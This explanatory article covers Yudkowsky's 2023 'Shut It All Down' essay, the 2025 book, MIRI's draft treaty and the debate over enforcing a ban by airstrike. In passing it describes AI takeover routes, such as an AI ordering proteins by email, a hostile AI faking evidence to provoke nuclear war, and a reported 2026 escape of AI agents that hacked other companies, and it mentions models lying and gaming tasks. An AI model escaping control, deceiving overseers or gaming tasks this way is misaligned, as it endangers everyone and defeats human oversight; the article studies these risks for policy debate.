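# Yudkowsky's 2023 "Shut It All Down" Essay and Its Place in the 2025 Dispute over AI Extinction Messaging

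## The essay, its author and the 2025 dispute in outline

On March 29, 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, published the essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* in TIME magazine. He argued that if anyone built an AI much smarter than humans with roughly the knowledge available at the time, the most likely result would be the death of everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on the largest AI projects and said governments should be willing to use airstrikes to destroy a data center that broke it. People who already worried about AI disagreed at once over whether he had helped or hurt their cause. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case at length in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and many of the 2023 arguments resumed.

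### Yudkowsky and MIRI before 2023

Yudkowsky was born in Chicago in 1979 and is self-taught, having attended neither high school nor college. In 2000 he and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to a January 2024 strategy update by Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, the founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky examined that assumption more closely and decided it was completely wrong. Around 2003, MIRI turned to the problem of making an AI pursue the goals that people want it to pursue, which researchers now call the alignment problem.

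From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built communities. Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays on reasoning and in 2009 founded LessWrong, the main forum of the "rationalists" who gathered around those essays. Many of the researchers, policy staff and funders who now work on severe risks from AI (the "safety community") have links to that forum or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. TIME's author note for the essay described Yudkowsky as "widely regarded as a founder of the field."

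MIRI's own research went less well. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematical theory about how an ideal reasoning agent would behave, and in 2017 it began a second program that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this second program had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI thought most of the field was either working on problems adjacent to the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. Its staff also expected to have little time. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median forecast put artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with a person's range of abilities) nine years away, though one researcher said 52.

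On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong, in what looked like an April Fools' joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". As Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and that survival was "unattainable". He still wanted people to keep improving the odds, however slightly, without fooling themselves about how bad they were.

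Until early 2023, MIRI had spoken mainly to technical people who might do alignment research themselves. Yudkowsky then took the message to a general audience, first in a long interview on the podcast *Bankless* in February 2023 and then in the TIME essay.

### Training runs, superintelligence and two pieces of jargon

Companies make a modern AI model in a training run. Engineers arrange billions of numbers in a mathematical structure, and computers then process trillions of words of text, gradually adjusting the numbers until the model performs well. Kraus, describing the process for lay readers, says it takes months. The finished numbers determine how the model behaves, but nobody can tell what it will do by reading them, which is a large part of why Yudkowsky thinks building such models is so dangerous.

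The chips that do this work are GPUs, graphics processors that can carry out many simple calculations at once. A leading company needs many thousands of them in a data center. Yudkowsky described GPU clusters to TIME readers as "the large computer farms where the most powerful AIs are refined." These sites are expensive and hard to hide, which makes the training run a natural target for anyone who wants governments to stop AI.

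Superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at nearly every mental task. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, a statement of the case by MIRI staff, define it more strictly as AI that substantially surpasses humans in *all* capacities, including economic, military and scientific ones. Yudkowsky and Soares require only almost every mental task in their book. Under either definition, the extinction warning concerns such systems, not the chatbots on the market when they wrote.

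People in the safety community say "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as insiders' slang, but in the fall of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests, including Bourgon, for theirs. Estimates differ widely. Bensinger and colleagues quote two from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI. He thought 10% was a reasonable number to give governments for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 he put the risk at more than 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

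These figures do not all measure the same thing. Hinton's first estimate covers 20 years, while Irving's has no time limit. Other people estimate the probability of doom *if* someone builds superintelligence. That number will be higher than their overall estimate if they think most of the danger comes from superintelligence and that humanity might not build it. A p(doom) is best read as a rough sign of where a person stands.

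The Overton window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of policies that someone can propose at a given time without being dismissed out of hand. In early 2023, a worldwide stop to AI training was well outside it. Much of the dispute over the essay rests on guesses about whether a blunt demand from a known figure would widen the window or only make that figure and his associates easier to ignore.

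### March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The model did very well on standardized tests written for people. Bourgon later wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected.

The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), appeared two weeks later. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organized it. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the labs did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would then police. The signatories said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might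 "outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and loss of control of civilization. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter's text.

The letter is dated March 22, but Yudkowsky treated March 29 as its publication date. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives March 29 as the day Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who founded the Quebec institute, signed it. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. Business Insider counted 1,125 names in its report on the essay. On March 31, Akhil (2023) put the number at more than 30,000 in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, although the institute's May 5 copy of the letter shows 27,565.

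Soares, then MIRI's executive director, signed the letter. Yudkowsky, also at MIRI, did not, and his essay, which TIME posted at 6:01 that evening, opens by explaining why. He respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. The airstrike sentence concerned what he called a "rogue datacenter", a large computing site operating in breach of the moratorium, including one in a country that never agreed to it.

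### From the essay to 2026

- March 30 and 31, 2023. Yudkowsky wrote two addenda to the TIME essay. In the first he answered people who had called it an incitement to violence, and in the second people who had read it as a proposal for nuclear strikes. The essay also came up at a White House press briefing. In the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one reader was glad to see the warning get that far, while another took the call for strikes as a sign that the community needed to reject "naive utilitarianism" in earnest.
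- May 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- January to June 2024. MIRI announced that policy and public communication would now come ahead of research. In May its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, named a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development as the goal and mentioned plans for a short book. The June newsletter from MIRI (2024) carried a summary of an argument by Rob Bensinger, a colleague, against an American race to superintelligence. It contains the sentence "If anyone builds it, everyone dies."
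- September 16, 2025. Little, Brown published the book by Yudkowsky and Soares under that title, and it became a bestseller. The authors call for an international treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.
- January 2026. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress.
- Summer 2026. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and in July hacked other companies, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow development down.
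- September 8, 2026. A researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) treated the episode as comedy, at considerable length.
- November 2026. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long been more hopeful than Yudkowsky, said that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

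### The two sides in 2025

Advocates of a halt, of whom Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI are the best known, want the extinction warning and the demand for a worldwide stop stated plainly and in public. They believe that extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with current methods, and that governments will accept a measure as drastic as a halt only once officials understand that their own children's lives are at stake. They think a milder message would at best produce a milder law, which would not be enough. They also argue that plain speech is more honest. Duleba wrote in MIRI's communications strategy that many people at more diplomatic organizations agree with MIRI in private but give the public a watered-down version. Her team rejected advice to be more diplomatic, knowing they might lose some opportunities for a while. The advocates are also encouraged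 by Yudkowsky's report in the essay that people outside the industry, when they first hear of the risk from superintelligence, tend to say that perhaps nobody should build it.

Critics within the safety community mostly agree that the risk is serious. They object to the messaging's certainty, the size of its demand or its tone, and a given critic may object to only one of these. Kraus, who used to work at the Center for AI Policy, finds the book's argument vivid but unproven, since nobody yet knows how hard alignment is or whether a hostile AI would actually win, though the review ends by granting that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. A reader of MIRI's 2024 update feared that if alignment research then seemed to make progress, whether real or only apparent, MIRI and the people associated with it would lose so much trust that nobody would listen to their other warnings.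 Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to that update, saying she expected more from technical evidence aimed at government advisers and decision makers in the labs than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Someone whose p(doom) is 10%, or even 50%, can want far stronger regulation and still think it a mistake to tell people that they will almost certainly die.

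## What the essay argued and what it demanded

Yudkowsky wrote for a general magazine, and his argument has seven steps that he does not present in order. He defends some of them and asserts others without support.

### The argument step by step

1. Superhuman AI may arrive without warning. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the important thresholds may not be obvious and that a lab might cross one without noticing. This is an assertion. The nearest thing to support is the later remark that nobody can decode the "giant inscrutable arrays" inside a model. He gives no date for superhuman AI, and the argument does not need one. If nobody can tell how far off the threshold is, any very large training run might cross it.

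2. Nobody knows how to make such an AI care about people. Here he does argue, though briefly. OpenAI's declared plan was to have a future AI work out alignment, and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all. If the field had to meet even the engineering standards for a road bridge, it would close the next day. He grants that people could in principle build an AI that cares. What he leaves undefended is the move from "we do not know how to make it care" to "it most likely will not care". Someone who thinks an AI picks up human concerns from human writing would get off here.

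3. An indifferent superhuman AI would kill everyone. This takes two claims, that the AI would have a reason to and that it would succeed. For the reason, Yudkowsky offers one line: "you are made of atoms it can use for something else." For the success he offers comparisons, among them a ten-year-old playing chess against the program Stockfish 15 and the 11th century fighting the 21st. He also describes one concrete route, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order and so gains a foothold outside computers. The comparisons convey what it is like to be hopelessly outmatched, but they do not establish that the AI would be that far ahead.

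4. There is no second try. This is the best-argued step. Engineers normally learn from failures, and nobody would be left to learn from this one. It follows directly if an indifferent superhuman AI would kill everyone. How much engineers could learn beforehand from the failures of weaker systems, which people do survive, is a question he does not take up.

5. Making superhuman AI safe could take decades. AI needed more than 60 years to get from the first proposals to the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky thought safety could reasonably take at least half as long. By safety he meant only that the AI does not kill literally everyone. Nothing ties the two durations together, so this is a weak estimate of how long the work would take. As an argument against a six-month pause it needs to be only roughly right.

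6. The labs cannot stop on their own. His evidence is testimony. Many researchers expect a catastrophe, he wrote, and more of them admit it in private than in public, but they keep working because others would carry on without them. He names none of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team, later put rough figures on the problem. If the United States stopped alone, they estimated, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A stop by both countries that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years.

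7. So governments must stop everyone. If the labs cannot stop, someone else has to stop them, and if an AI built in any country would kill people in all of them, the ban has to be worldwide. The conclusion follows from the other steps, provided that a ban would work. Yudkowsky does not argue in the essay that it would, and he wrote two days later that he did not expect governments to adopt it.

Yudkowsky also said that, although none of the danger depends on whether AIs are conscious, developers might create conscious beings without knowing it and then own them. He thought that after one more jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, nobody could justifiably call a model "probably not self-aware". He took that ignorance as a further reason to stop.

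### The terms of the moratorium

The demand itself fills only a few lines of the essay:

- an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs;
- no exception for governments or militaries;
- the closure of all large GPU clusters;
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, which governments would lower over the years as training methods become more efficient;
- tracking of every GPU sold;
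- immediate agreements between countries, so that the work does not move abroad, with airstrikes as the means of last resort against a site that breaks the ban;
- possibly, an exception for AIs that developers train only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and never to the point where the AIs talk or plan. Yudkowsky would have dropped this at once if it complicated matters.

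Yudkowsky does not say how large a "large" run or cluster is, where the ceiling should start, who would inspect anything, or what would have to happen before governments could lift the ban. His most sweeping demand, if taken literally, is the closure of GPU clusters. Companies use the same kinds of chips to train models and to run them for customers, so closing every large cluster would have shut down much of the existing ChatGPT service as well as blocking its successors. He describes the clusters as places where companies refine their most powerful AIs, which suggests that he mainly had training in mind, but the wording is ambiguous.

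### Why the ban falls on training

The essay says governments should stop the making of AI, though they usually regulate what people do with a dangerous technology. It doesn't explicitly explain this choice, but part of the reason follows from Yudkowsky's argument. If a lab can cross the threshold without noticing and humanity gets no second try, a rule that applies only once somebody misuses a finished model comes too late.

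In 2025 the largest data centers held hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and a leading company needed them for months to train one model. Each chip drew about as much power as an average American home. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, examines how hard it would be to hide such a site. Satellites can detect the buildings, their heat and their power lines. A government could put the chips inside a mountain and power them with diesel generators, but 200,000 chips would need about 20 tank trucks of fuel every day. The chips are also hard to make in secret. Most come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which depends on machines the size of a school bus that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

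A finished model is much harder to control than its training, since people can copy it and run it on far less hardware. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments have to act before a dangerous model exists. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe when it runs, governments must police the use of AI as well as its training, which requires far more intrusive inspections. The same is true of a model that can do much of AI research itself, because it could find more efficient methods that make limits on hardware useless. A ban on training is therefore the milder option only until someone trains such a model.

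### The steps a newcomer would miss

Early readers complained that the essay leaves out things a newcomer needs. In the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader shared reactions from friends outside the field. One friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, and another noticed missing steps in the argument.

Yudkowsky describes an AI that is indifferent to people, not one that wants to kill them. But newcomers need to know why indifference would be lethal, and he leaves out the two ideas specialists usually use to explain it. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a smarter AI need not be a kinder one. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off. The line about atoms relies on both ideas,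 so it is hard to understand for a reader who has never met them. Scher and colleagues at least explain that an AI might kill people deliberately, to prevent them from building a rival to it, or as a side effect of pursuing goals in which human survival plays no part.

As further evidence that nobody knows how to align an AI, they point out that developers in 2025 still could not reliably stop users from talking models into forbidden answers, or stop the models from lying and gaming their tasks. They object to OpenAI's plan to have AI solve alignment, which Yudkowsky had said should make any sensible person panic, because an AI strong enough to solve the problem may already be dangerous. They concede that the plan might work if companies were much more careful, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

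Yudkowsky says just as little about verification. He wants governments to track GPU sales and mentions intelligence reports about foreign clusters. He does not say how anyone would find the GPUs companies had already bought, or how an inspector in a data center would tell a forbidden training run from ordinary service to customers.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that an op-ed has to be short, and that he was writing for the public, not specialists. This defense seems right about verification, since nobody expects inspection procedures in a magazine. It is less convincing about the AI's goals, which he could have covered in a paragraph. He included a longer passage on machine consciousness that he called an aside.

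Length cannot be the whole explanation either, because the complaint came back in 2025 about a 233-page book. Transformer's *Book Review* described the core of the argument as intuitive, but found no satisfactory account of why an AI with strange goals would have to exterminate people. It also asked why policymakers should choose these measures over other proposals. A commenter replied that even 233 pages cannot cover everything and pointed to the book's online resources. That is a good answer for the policy measures, because the website and the draft agreement contain most of the detail that the essay lacked.

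### What changed by late 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares kept the core of the 2023 demand. *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the book's website, says humanity should "globally ban advanced AI development for a long period of time." The website also includes a model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published its own revised version, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the agreement's fifteen articles. Training limits in both drafts are in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a chip performs), and hardware limits are in H100s, named after the Nvidia chip that was among the most common in AI data centers in mid-2025.

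| | TIME essay, 2023 | Book and website, 2025 | Draft agreement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Indefinite | Long, but not forever | Until the danger has passed, potentially decades |
| Training | A falling ceiling, no figure | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips | Closure of large clusters, tracking of sales | Monitoring above 8 top chips of 2024 (book) or 16 H100s (model treaty) | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
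| Research | No restriction | Ban on publishing more efficient methods | Ban or supervision, depending on the research |
| Existing models | Unclear | Continued use under monitoring | Continued use under monitoring |
| Exceptions | Perhaps narrow biology | Medicine, self-driving cars, safety tests | Narrow uses such as medicine |
| Governing body | None | Agency with a 15-member council | Council of the US and China |

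MIRI's team would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP mark that GPT-4 was the first model to pass. About 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. The signatories of the pause letter, by contrast, wanted to stop at GPT-4. Under the MIRI proposal, any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They chose a cautious limit because setting it too high could be fatal.

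Yudkowsky and Soares reason the same way about chips in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. Their limit of eight is where monitoring begins, and governments could still permit larger clusters under supervision. They argue that too low a limit would hamper only a few people with interesting projects, since nine H100s cost at least $270,000, but that too high a limit would kill everyone. They did not derive the number eight from anything, and their model treaty doubles it, with a note that 16 is probably still safe for some time. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own a cluster of that size.

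The model treaty's limit on unmonitored chips would make a banned training run very slow. By the treaty's figures, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that escapes monitoring, perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would need two years of uninterrupted work to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which training is banned, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at their peak. The same cluster could reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which runs need approval, in about a week, so governments would depend much more on people reporting these smaller runs.

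### Why the authors added a ban on research

The largest addition since 2023 is the restriction on research. Yudkowsky had already seen that reaching a given level of ability would take less computation over time, so he asked for a ceiling that moves downward. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. To hold AI at the same level, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 10²⁴/3ᵗ after *t* years. After five years it would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the level at which monitoring starts in the draft agreement. The limit on clusters would shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Governments would eventually have to inspect ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong in any case.

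Progress also comes in jumps. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that today's language models use. According to the same estimate, it cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Inspectors watching for a steady decline would get little warning of another such discovery. Lowering the ceiling therefore cannot sustain the ban for long by itself, and making the ban last for decades also requires slowing the research.

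In *Why a research ban?* Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if publishing better algorithms were a crime, "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" would obey the law, and so would almost every company. They give no source for the figure. The small number of people who can do this research is a better reason to think a ban could slow it. Their website puts the likely number in the hundreds or low thousands, and Scher and colleagues put it in the thousands or tens of thousands.

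The model treaty would restrict research on better training methods, more efficient chips, training spread over many scattered computers, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. An international agency would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which nobody may fund, teach or publish. To check compliance, the agency could interview researchers and keep track of where they live and work. In the closest American precedent, the government treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The Supreme Court might have ruled in 1979 on whether that violates the freedom of speech, but the government dropped the case. A country with strong protections for speech could find the treaty's research restrictions harder to accept than any limit on data centers, and Yudkowsky asked for nothing like them in 2023.

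### Softer terms and remaining costs

In other respects the later proposals are milder. Companies could keep running existing models such as ChatGPT in data centers that inspectors watch. The model treaty also expands the narrow biology exception, which Yudkowsky had been willing to drop. Two thirds of the governing council could authorize training for medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety evaluations, even above the ceiling. Militaries still get no exception, although inspectors could handle sites differently if they are sensitive for national security.

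Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book that their measures "won't make much of a difference in most people's daily lives", a line that Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes as an example of "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". The line is fair if it means that people would keep their laptops and chatbots, but it leaves out the benefits they would miss from better AI. Scher and colleagues are more open about the drawbacks. They list these forgone benefits, the loss of America's technological lead, the cost to industry and financial markets, the risk of leaked secrets, and some danger that governments would abuse the monitoring. They still think that racing to build superintelligence carries a greater danger of tyranny, because one to ten people might end up controlling it.

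Another objection is that no government would agree. Leading companies train their best models on tens of thousands of chips, far more than the limit of eight. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports that more mainstream safety organizations think the book's policies cannot be implemented and would wreck the world economy if they were. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will did not exist in 2025 and propose working toward an agreement in stages. In MIRI's outline, the United States and China would begin by tracking their own chips and promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would accept binding limits on training only after testing ways to check on each other.

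The case for the draft agreement also assumes less than the essay does. Yudkowsky asked for the moratorium because he expected everyone to die without it. Scher and colleagues share MIRI's pessimism, but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement, since governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

### Who would decide, and when it would end

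Most of the added detail concerns verification. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, because neither Washington nor Beijing would believe the other's voluntary declarations. Under the model treaty, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into declared sites. Inspectors could install cameras there, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work elsewhere to check whether the owner had described it truthfully. If they could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

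The two texts differ most on who decides. The model treaty's council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most things by majority. An application for a medium-sized training run is automatically approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. In the November version, the council at first includes only the United States and China and acts only when both agree. Inspectors from both countries must approve each medium-sized run on site. This arrangement matches where AI development is concentrated and gives each country strong assurance about the other. It also seems to let either country block a finding against itself, leaving the other to rely on its own intelligence services.

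Yudkowsky named no condition for ending the moratorium. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website concedes that monitoring cannot last forever and that humanity will need some other way out. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions include a field of alignment research with years of success and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also mention a single AI project under worldwide supervision, an idea Yudkowsky and Soares reject for now. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, they compare such a project to a collaboration of alchemists, who could not turn lead into gold together any more than they could alone.

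## Airstrikes and nuclear risk as treaty enforcement

A worldwide ban needs a way to deal with any country that refuses to join. Yudkowsky proposed one in two short passages near the end of the essay, and people have argued ever since about what those passages mean and whether the proposal is wise.

### What the two passages propose

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that if intelligence reports indicate a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, other governments should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. Allied nuclear powers, he wrote, should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange if that's what it takes" to make large training runs less likely.

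Together, the passages propose a conventional strike on a data center in a country that has not signed the treaty, even if that country has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them in response. Construction alone could prompt the strike, so it could happen before anyone had trained an AI there. The allies would strike knowing that the country might carry out its threat.

Yudkowsky did not propose using nuclear weapons. The second passage doesn't say who would fire them, and because its subject is "allied nuclear countries", a hurried reader could easily assume the allies would. In the addendum of March 31, he explained that he meant a nuclear exchange started by the other country, and wrote that the taboo against first use "continues to make sense to me." The airstrikes he proposed were meant to enforce an international agreement, which did not exist in 2023, so he was not calling for anyone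 to be bombed at that time.

### Why announce it in advance

The addendum also explains why Yudkowsky thought governments should state such a policy in advance. In its example, Britain, the United States and China come to believe that a large training run could kill everyone. Russia starts building a large GPU cluster and promises a nuclear response to any attack on it. If Russia expects the allies to back down, but the allies think they have no choice but to strike, this could lead to a nuclear war that a clear warning might have prevented. Yudkowsky added that this would be true even if the allies were wrong about AI, because Russia has to consider what they believe and will do.

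He wrote that both world wars started through this kind of lack of clarity. The Second World War is an awkward example, because Britain publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939 and Germany still invaded five months later. A warning helps only if the other side believes it. The argument also assumes that the allies have already decided to strike. Announcing that decision is surely safer for them than keeping quiet, but the argument doesn't help a government that is still deciding whether to adopt the policy.

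Most international agreements, including those on nuclear weapons, bind only the countries that sign them, and Yudkowsky conceded to his critics that an alliance declaring its intent to strike a non-signatory would be "extraordinary". But he thought such an alliance was at least possible, whereas a plan that needed every country to sign voluntarily was not.

The annotated model treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website shows why Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept a weaker treaty. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear powers. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived these four additional nuclear powers, but if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, humanity would not survive even one country building it.

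### The precedents

Yudkowsky's example of a strike on a non-signatory was Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He thought Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons by the time it invaded Kuwait. Others discussing the essay added Israel's 2007 destruction of a suspected covert reactor in Syria. In both cases Israel bombed a single site because of what the site might later produce, and no war followed.

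The strikes otherwise differ from what Yudkowsky proposed. Neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so neither could threaten the nuclear retaliation that the second passage discusses. No treaty authorized the strikes, and Israel acted without a coalition. It is also uncertain how much the Osirak strike achieved, since Iraq ran a nuclear program later in the 1980s that international inspectors failed to find.

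Scher and colleagues give more precedents in the commentary to their draft agreement. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, a computer program that wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Iraq was bombed in 1998 after it refused to cooperate with United Nations weapons inspectors. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, also cites the American strike as evidence that this kind of enforcement has been done before.

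States have bombed nuclear programs, but only in countries without nuclear weapons. North Korea is the nearest thing to a test against a country that acquired them. MIRI's technical governance team calls it a good historical example of how the world can respond, because most countries imposed crippling sanctions. But North Korea still built nuclear weapons, so it is a weak precedent for a policy that has to succeed every time.

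### The critique of brinkmanship

On March 30, 2023, the day before Yudkowsky's clarification, the pseudonymous writer titotal posted a detailed attack on the idea to the Effective Altruism Forum, titled *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*. Brinkmanship means pushing a confrontation to the edge of war so that the other side gives way. titotal (2023) took the second passage to mean threatening to bomb data centers in nuclear-armed countries, which is close to what Yudkowsky said the next day he had meant. titotal conceded that the proposal might make sense for someone who thinks doom is nearly certain, but wrote the post for the majority of forum readers, who thought doom much less likely.

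The first of the four objections is that such threats fail. Suppose Xi Jinping decided that AI was about to kill everyone, and gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research before China bombed Silicon Valley's data centers. titotal put the chance that Washington would comply at under 1%. American officials would suspect a bluff and expect that conceding would bring more demands. They would more likely speed up AI research in the hope of finding a defense, and move the data centers somewhere safe from bombs. When the deadline came, China would have to back down or risk nuclear war.

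RobertM, a commenter, replied that this was not blackmail, because the coalition would not be trying to extract anything. It would want only that no such data center exist, and would make no further demands. Another commenter, Daniel_Eth, described an escalation that starts with a polite request and goes through diplomacy and sanctions before anyone makes a military threat. titotal responded by proposing a comparison between two treaties, identical except that one includes a clause about bombing data centers in nuclear-armed countries. The clause matters only when such a country has already resisted requests, diplomacy and sanctions, and at that point the coalition is again issuing the ultimatum.

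titotal did allow that the threat might work after a disaster. If an AI trained on a cluster like GPT-4's had killed millions of people, both sides might already think of large clusters as weapons. This seems the right place to locate the disagreement. The threat is most likely to work on leaders who already fear AI, and those leaders have the least reason to build the data center. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the second half of that on the If Anyone Builds It website. They admit that a leader who saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might go ahead, and they predict that even this leader would not want to test a determined coalition of great powers. Nothing in the historical record shows whether that holds when the leader has nuclear weapons.

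titotal also argued that a world this worried would have better tools. Governments willing to risk nuclear war over AI could spend billions or even trillions on alignment research, and could cut a defiant country off from trade, chips and the internet. All that effort would lower the risk from AI, which would weaken the case for risking a nuclear war over what remained. The commenter Larks objected that the world takes murder seriously too, and still sends police who will use force if someone resists arrest. As David Mathers pointed out, that argument would justify state violence against any threat whatever, and so does not answer objections to this particular use of it.

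MIRI's later work moves closer to titotal's position. Its governance team relies first on denying chips to countries outside the agreement. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. A nuclear-armed country with few chips would seldom be worth bombing. The United States and China are harder cases because they hold so much of the hardware. Either could leave the agreement after 12 months' notice. It would have to help neutralize its large clusters before it left, and the other members could still act against it if it then raced for superintelligence. The kind of confrontation titotal feared therefore seems most dangerous between these two founding members.

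The moral objection concerns small states. titotal imagined Uganda building an AI to find a cure for a local disease. Foreign governments with which it had signed no treaty would order it to stop and bomb it if it refused. titotal noted that effective altruists had repeatedly told one another since the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX not to do ethically dubious things for a good cause. RobertM thought the example too contrived to count for much and compared the project to forcing other people to play Russian roulette. He argued that the rest of the world may step in even at a 10% risk. Daniel_Eth agreed that force against a non-signatory could be legitimate, but acknowledged that governments have used false claims about weapons of mass destruction to excuse immoral wars.

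The exceptions for medicine in the later drafts would make it easier for Uganda to pursue the cure without defying the coalition, and MIRI would offer poorer countries technical help and access to the coalition's computers. But Uganda would have to join the coalition first. Non-members may not own the controlled chips, so a government that objected to the terms would have to give up the cure or defy the coalition.

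The last objection is that a hostile AI could exploit the policy. An AI that wanted people dead and could survive a nuclear war would have a reason to start one. titotal suggested that it could do this without a secret cluster, by faking evidence of one in Russia and waiting for the coalition to issue its ultimatum. RobertM replied that in a world with such an AI everyone is already dead, and that a nuclear war would also harm the AI considerably. Daniel_Eth doubted that a mind able to outwit all of humanity would need this trick.

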